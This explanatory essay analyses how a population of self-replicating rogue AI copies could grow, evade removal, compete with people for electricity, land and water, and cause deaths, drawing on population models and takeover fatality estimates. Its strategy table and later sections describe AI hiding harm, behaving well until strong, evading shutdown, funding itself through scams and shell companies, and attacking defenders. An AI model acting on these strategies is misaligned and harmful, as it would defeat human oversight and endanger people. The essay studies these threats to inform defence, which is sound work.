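In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group prevents only about 2.4% of the remaining failures, so the population needs about 463 copies before it can grow. A laboratory that tested 16 copies would see no sign that a larger group could grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend increasing the number of agents gradually, measuring how their abilities change, and repeating the tests for each new model.

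The critical size depends heavily on β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β for one OpenAI model from published results with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of writing programs that exploit known software flaws, the estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. With everything else in the example unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,780 copies at the lower value and 88 at the higher one. Each estimate comes from only three data points, and the test did not involve replication.

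The model also assumes that the mix of agents stays the same, that each success adds copies in proportion to the population, and that machines never run short. It assumes people remove the same fraction of copies however many there are, although a larger population might be easier to notice. If all the copies have to communicate through one channel with limited capacity, the benefit of cooperation eventually stops increasing as copies are added, and the population may never be able to grow. If copies in large groups interfere with each other, growth may be possible only within a range, about 761 to 2,610 copies in one version of the example.

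A critical size would help people trying to remove the copies. Suppose κ is 2 in the main example, so that 40% of copies disappear during each attempt. If 50% disappeared instead, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. People would not need to find every copy, because the survivors would dwindle once their number fell below the critical size. The comparison with antibiotics is too pessimistic in this case. But if a copy working alone can replace itself faster than copies disappear, there is no critical size, and the population could grow back from a few survivors.

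### Past deaths and expected ones

Crawley and Tanaka's equations don't depend on whether the copies can plan, but planning could change how *q* and μ develop. Bacteria become resistant to a drug as it kills the susceptible ones, whereas an AI that plans could prepare for a method of removal before losing any copies to it.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compared the speed of selection, learning and deliberate search in a mathematical model. The environment changed, and only one member of the population in 10,000 already behaved in the way that now worked best. With selection alone, the population took about 145 generations to make up 99% of the growth it was losing. The well-adapted members multiplied only about 8% faster per generation than the rest, so they needed about 114 generations just to become equally common. The population needed 22 generations if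 offspring inherited what their parents had learned, and 6.2 if members also tried a new variant of their behaviour in each generation and built on it.

These figures depend on the numbers Lo and Zhao chose and on their assumption that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction. The difference has a more general cause, which is that selection can only spread a behaviour that some member of the population already has. If no member has it and no mutation introduces it, the population can't adapt by selection.

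An AI population could both evolve and plan. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict what abilities it needs to survive, then find suitable code and add it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from other lineages, but they don't look for the gene they need.

Planners can also be wrong about the future. When Lo and Zhao gave their agents a mistaken target, the more the agents searched, the sooner they reached it. Only selection, which depended on actual results, corrected the population, and it could take a very long time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made a similar mistake, because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make. An AI might likewise attack people because it wrongly saw them as a threat.

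Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI in charge of its own development would not undergo blind selection, even if it had escaped human control. But selection can act on plans as well as mutations. If copies follow different plans and pass them on, the plans that produce the most copies will become more common, whatever the planners intended. An AI could prevent this by making only exact copies and deleting any that changed. Its goals would then stay the same, whether they were good or bad for people.

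### How foresight could change the harm

An AI that expected people to remove harmful copies might avoid doing harm, hide the harm, or attack the people who would respond. The table applies Crawley and Tanaka's formula for independent copies to these options, with κ = 2 and invented values for the other parameters.

| Strategy | Chance of success, *q* | Share of copies lost, μ | Growth per interval |
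|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the effects on people | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Avoid harm | 0.06 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| Hide the harm | 0.07 | 0.06 | +0.08 |
| Attack the defenders and succeed | 0.08 | 0.02 | +0.14 |
| Attack the defenders and fail | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.34 |

A pathogen population would stop ignoring the effects on its victims only after losing many members, whereas a planner could rule out ignoring them in advance. Hiding the harm is slightly better for the AI than avoiding it, but avoiding it would be better if people improved at finding hidden copies and μ for hiding rose to 0.08. An attack beats hiding on average only if its chance of success is above 87.5%.

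The same AI might therefore leave people alone while they could easily defeat it, but attack them once they couldn't. Its good behaviour in the first situation would be poor evidence of how it would behave in the second. The harm it caused would also change from a by-product to a means of achieving its goals.

These calculations apply only to an AI trying to keep its copies running. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI hiding its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair criticism of some evolutionary arguments, but an AI's goal need not have evolved. Guan and colleagues told their worm to infect as many machines as possible. An AI with other goals might use its foresight to protect people, for example by shutting down copies that were slowing a hospital's computers.

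Planning could also produce restraint that selection cannot. If people responded to harm by shutting down whole data centres, selection would not favour harmless copies, but copies that foresaw the shutdown could all agree to hold back. The truces between copies of Claude Mythos 5 suggest that some models can reach such agreements, although older models in the same experiment mostly kept fighting. An agreement could also break down if one copy's instructions changed, since that copy could multiply faster while the others held back.

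### Which predictions from pathogens still apply

Selection on a pathogen isn't affected by the deaths of victims the pathogen doesn't need, so the harm to them may be large or small. This prediction fails for an AI that plans, which could target the people most likely to remove it, or could avoid hurting anyone. The prediction that harmful strains do best early in an epidemic may also fail, because such an AI could stay harmless while it was spreading and become dangerous only when it was hard to remove.

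Other predictions don't depend on how the replicator adapts. To grow, a population of planners still has to gain copies faster than it loses them, so securing machines and deleting copies would work against it too. If people remove only the copies they notice, the hidden ones will remain, whether a mutation, a reworded instruction or a plan made them hard to find. Traits that nobody selected can also change along with those that help copies spread, as accuracy did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

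How much an AI population relied on planning would probably depend on the size of the model. Models small enough to run on a TV box would plan badly, so a population of them might improve mainly because the worst copies failed. More capable models could plan much further ahead, but fewer machines could run them.

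## How an AI that seeks computing power could harm people

A self-replicating AI needs computers and electricity, which people also need. It could harm people by overloading the computers that run their services, by taking resources they need to live, or by attacking them because they might shut it down. The comparison with pathogens applies to the first two harms, which are by-products of the AI's growth, but not to attacks, which the AI would use to avoid being shut down.

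### Why an AI would seek resources

The best-known arguments that AI would take resources from people start from its goals rather than from copying. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a robot whose only goal was to play chess. It would resist being unplugged because it couldn't play chess while unplugged. Extra space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid hurting people.

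In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to goals that seem easy to satisfy. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. It would do this only if acquiring the extra resources didn't interfere with its other goals. Bostrom also allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI that can't easily gather resources or that faces equally powerful competitors.

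In a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's argument. He concluded that if an AI's desires were random, we should not think it more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. One objection is that his models leave out actions whose only purpose is to put the AI in a better position later.

This dispute matters less for self-replicating AI. A copy can't replicate without gaining machines, so the AI systems that become numerous will be those that acquired machines, whatever goals they started with. The chytrid fungus has no goals, yet it spreads across a frog's skin for the same reason. Bostrom's argument is still useful because it explains why an AI would take more than its copies need, which copying alone doesn't explain.

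### Failures of services on occupied machines

An AI could overload computers and networks, as the Slammer and Welchia worms did. The comparison with pathogens fits this harm well because the harm is a by-product that falls on bystanders.

Many small failures could add up to a large number of deaths. Suppose copies of an AI slowed the computers of hospitals and ambulance services enough to raise the world's death rate by 1%. About 60 million people die each year, so that would be 600,000 more deaths a year. A hospital with 1,000 deaths a year would have ten more, but its count varies by about 30 from year to year by chance. A bad influenza season could also hide the increase in national figures. Staff would notice the slow computers long before anyone noticed the extra deaths, but might not treat the slowness as an emergency.

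Service failures severe enough to threaten everyone would also disable the computers that host the AI. If copies overloaded the computers that control electricity grids and caused a long blackout, data centres would switch to backup generators, which usually have fuel for a few days. The copies would stop running when that fuel ran out, at about the time that people ran short of clean water and refrigerated food. This is an ordinary virulence trade-off, but it would limit the copies too late to help the people in the blackout.

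### Competition for electricity, land and water

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which builds things from individual atoms. He wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you," but could use your atoms for something else. It could rearrange the solar system to suit its goal, and people would survive only if the goal took them into account.

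Taken literally, this would make people the AI's food, as frogs are for the fungus. But all human bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly a tenth of the cement the world makes in a year, so they would supply little material. Losing what they live on is a much greater danger to people. Nate Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, we "tend to die as a side effect". Bengio gives the example of an AI that could destroy humanity incidentally by turning most of the planet into computing infrastructure to achieve a goal people gave it.

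These scenarios involve far more computing than exists today. The world generates a little over 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3,500 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the computing equipment in the largest data center operating in September 2026 could draw 946 megawatts. It would take about 370 of these data centers to use a tenth of the world's electricity, or 350 gigawatts.

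| What the copies run on | Approximate power | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million hijacked TV boxes, at 5 watts each | 10 megawatts | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 H100 chips, with servers and cooling | 14 megawatts | 0.0004% |
| The largest AI data centre | 946 megawatts | 0.03% |
| All the world's data centres in 2024 | 50 gigawatts | 1.5% |
| 370 of the largest AI data centres | 350 gigawatts | 10% |

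The H100 is a data-centre chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. According to the essay on the Longterm Wiki, METR's researchers disagree about whether rogue agents with only the minimum abilities needed to replicate would ever control more than 10,000 H100s. Even 10,000 would use only 1/25,000 of the power in the table's last row. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so an AI could not reach a tenth of the world's electricity by taking over existing machines. Many of those machines are already running, so taking them over would increase electricity use only by the difference between their usual load and a full one.

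To use much more, an AI would have to pay for new chips and power stations. METR suggests that rogue agents could make money from business email scams, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get paid. A 5% share of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2 an hour for each chip, $300 million would rent about 17,000 H100s for a year. Using 350 gigawatts would take about 250 million H100s, which would cost about $4.4 trillion a year to rent, roughly the size of Japan's economy. Crime could fund a dangerous group of agents, but an AI that used this much electricity would have to be a large part of the legal economy.

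The effect on people would depend on how fast the AI's demand for electricity grew. The world's supply has recently grown by 3% to 4% a year, so an AI using a tenth of it would take up about three years of growth. If the AI's demand rose over a decade, power companies could build enough capacity to meet most of it, and people would mainly face higher prices. The same increase within months would cause blackouts or rationing.

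Land would run short much later than electricity. A solar farm averages roughly 10 watts per square metre over a year, so 350 gigawatts would need 35,000 square kilometres, which is about the size of Taiwan and equal to 0.2% of the world's cropland. Covering a tenth of all cropland would produce about 16,000 gigawatts, more than four times the world's current electricity supply. An AI that took farmland on that scale would already have transformed the world's energy industry.

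A town can run short of water even when there is plenty elsewhere. If cooling a data centre evaporates 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the largest AI data centre would evaporate about 41 million litres a day at full power, as much as 270,000 people use at home at 150 litres each. In a dry region this could harm people, even though the data centre would use only a tiny fraction of the electricity needed to affect the world's supply.

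Computing would have to grow enormously to change the whole planet. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. To release that much heat directly, computers would have to use about 1.9 million gigawatts, more than 500 times the world's present electricity supply. An industry that started out using as much electricity as the world now produces, and doubled every year, would reach that level in about nine years. No industry of that size has ever grown so fast, and robots would have to build most of this one.

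### Whether harm on this scale could stay unnoticed

Electricity grids have to match supply to demand continuously, so their operators could not overlook an extra 350 gigawatts. An AI also could not hide that demand by spreading it across people's homes, because at 5 watts each it would need 70 billion TV boxes, more than eight for every person on Earth.

People could notice the demand for computing power without knowing that a rogue AI is behind it. METR suggests that agents could obtain chips through shell companies, which exist on paper to conceal ownership. A power company would see a customer that paid its bills, and a local government might welcome the investment. An AI population that took enough resources to threaten humanity would be too large to hide, so it could escape removal only by passing as an ordinary business.

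Competition for resources only partly resembles the spread of a pathogen. A slime mould deprived the eelgrass limpet of eelgrass without feeding on the limpet itself, and an AI could similarly take resources that people need. But the slime mould didn't need the limpets' cooperation. As long as an AI has to obtain power and land from people, they can refuse to sell, raise the price or pass laws against it. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to control people.

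### Attacks on people who could shut the AI down

An AI that seeks resources can harm people as a means to its goal. Bostrom argues that an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself. In a footnote, he adds that people might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

Bengio expects major harm if people compete with a superintelligent AI for resources or power, or if they become a resource or an obstacle. For example, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus to kill much of the human population, because people cause the problem. These deaths would be a means to the AI's goal, not a result of its consuming computing power or copying itself.

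An AI could evade attempts to shut it down, much as pathogens evade the immune system, but unlike a pathogen it could identify the people in charge of those attempts before encountering them. A small number of copies could therefore do far more harm than you would expect from their electricity use.

### How deaths from an AI takeover might divide

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how many deaths would be incidental and how many strategic if AI systems that defy their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that, on average, about half of living people would die, and that there would be a 25% chance of human extinction.

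| Cause | Kind of harm | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth of AI-run industry | Mostly by-product | 30% of people on average | 15% |
| Taking or keeping power | Instrumental | 25% of people on average, unless industry has already caused extinction | 5%, under the same condition |
| A desire to kill or drastically alter people | Harm as a goal in itself | 8% chance that many die | 4% |

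Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the exact percentages mean little. The estimates also apply only after an AI takeover, a much more extreme situation than a population of copies running on stolen machines. The division between causes is imperfect, because his examples of deaths from industrial growth include AI systems killing people who are mildly in the way, which is instrumental harm.

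His reasoning about by-product deaths is more useful than the totals. If the AI systems had no reason to keep people alive, he thinks industrial growth would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans or using up the living world for energy and materials. But sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month and lose the AI systems less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them, as might one that expected to trade with others who cared, such as aliens it met later.

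In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however much that share could buy. This clarifies his argument but doesn't show how likely such an AI is. He later put the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity at about 35%, higher than his earlier estimate.

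Greenblatt acknowledges that slight concern for people might not be enough if several AI systems were racing one another and could not coordinate. Suppose two of them double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to move people into shelters. It then has half as much industry as its rival. An AI without competitors would lose almost nothing from such a delay, but this one could lose most of the resources they are competing for. Copies under natural selection would face the same problem, and most might have no concern for people.

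Commenters also debated whether killing people would help an AI take power. One argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have good reason to release a deadly virus once it had enough robots, because people could otherwise fight back or build a competing AI. Greenblatt answered that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response while the AI was still gaining power. Others pointed out that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, whereas an AI might not. Greenblatt agreed that having many rogue AIs in different situations would raise the chance that one of them would benefit from mass deaths.

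### AI depends on industries that people run

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose the computers that host it. AI Impacts calls this suicide for the AI, because people run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips. Data-centre chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on a few specialised companies around the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of their engineers.

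An AI that can plan therefore has a reason to spare people, much as a pathogen's need for living hosts can favour restraint. AI Impacts considers whether the AI could first learn to run these industries without people. It would have to practise, since relying on untested skills would be risky, and people would notice an AI running chip factories more easily than one lying about its goals. A reader replied that AI Impacts overstates the difficulty because it doesn't look for partial solutions, as an AI facing the problem would.

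How many people an AI needs matters as much as whether it needs any. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *Asterisk* magazine, Ajeya Cotra of METR guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity. Those workers also need food, medicine and a functioning society, so the AI would indirectly depend on many more. But this dependence would not protect everyone equally, because someone whose work has no connection to chips or electricity could lose access to both without reducing the AI's supply.

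Lee thinks the necessary workers would be hard to replace because they are widely scattered. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there for the remaining 1%. Cotra warns that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, it might find enough willing helpers or force people to help.

AI would no longer depend on people if machines could do all this work. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes this milestone as an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. Automated industry would then be the AI's reservoir, as the chorus frogs were for the chytrid fungus.

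Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. She thinks humanoid robots are limited mainly by their control software, which better AI would improve. Future AI might also invent different kinds of machines, including microscopic ones that copy themselves. Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He points to small delivery robots, which worked well six years earlier but still hadn't spread everywhere. Humanoid robots would also need better hands and would have to run for long periods without expensive repairs.

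On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides AI's path to independence from people into three stages. At adequacy, machines could just barely keep producing AI hardware and electricity without people. At parity, removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if people stopped taking part, because working with them and feeding them would use more resources than they contributed. An AI with long-term goals might spare people at adequacy, since losing their help would slow it down badly, but at supremacy it would have no economic reason to spare them.

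People might see this change coming. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that the machines replacing people would have to form an economy about as large as today's, which would be hard to hide. But companies are already trying to automate factories, mines and power stations because it is profitable. A rogue AI might not need to build a secret economy if people built an automated one for their own use.

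### Why copies might destroy what they all need

A self-replicating AI without foresight might harm people even while it depends on them. Suppose a million copies share the world's computing power, and each can grow 1% larger by doing something that harms the people who maintain it. If every copy did this, the supply of computing power would fall by half. If only one did, the supply would fall by 0.00005%. That copy would gain 20,000 times as much as it lost, so natural selection would favour the harmful behaviour until the copies had destroyed half of their supply.

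Planning helps only if the planner controls enough of the population. In this example, a planner that controls every copy would hold back, because it would lose half the total supply to gain 1%. One that controls a tenth of the copies would also hold back, because it would lose 5% of the total to gain the same 1%. But even if it fully understood the consequences, a group with less than 2% of the copies would still benefit from doing the harm, unless it could reach an agreement with the others.

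The delay before the damage affected the copies would also matter. Many copies would lose power within days or weeks if the people who run electricity grids stopped working, but existing chips would keep working for years if chip factories closed. If each chip lasted six years and the chips' ages were evenly spread, half would still be running after three years. A population that doubled every month could in principle double 36 times in those three years, so selection would have favoured the fastest-growing copies long before the chip shortage became severe.
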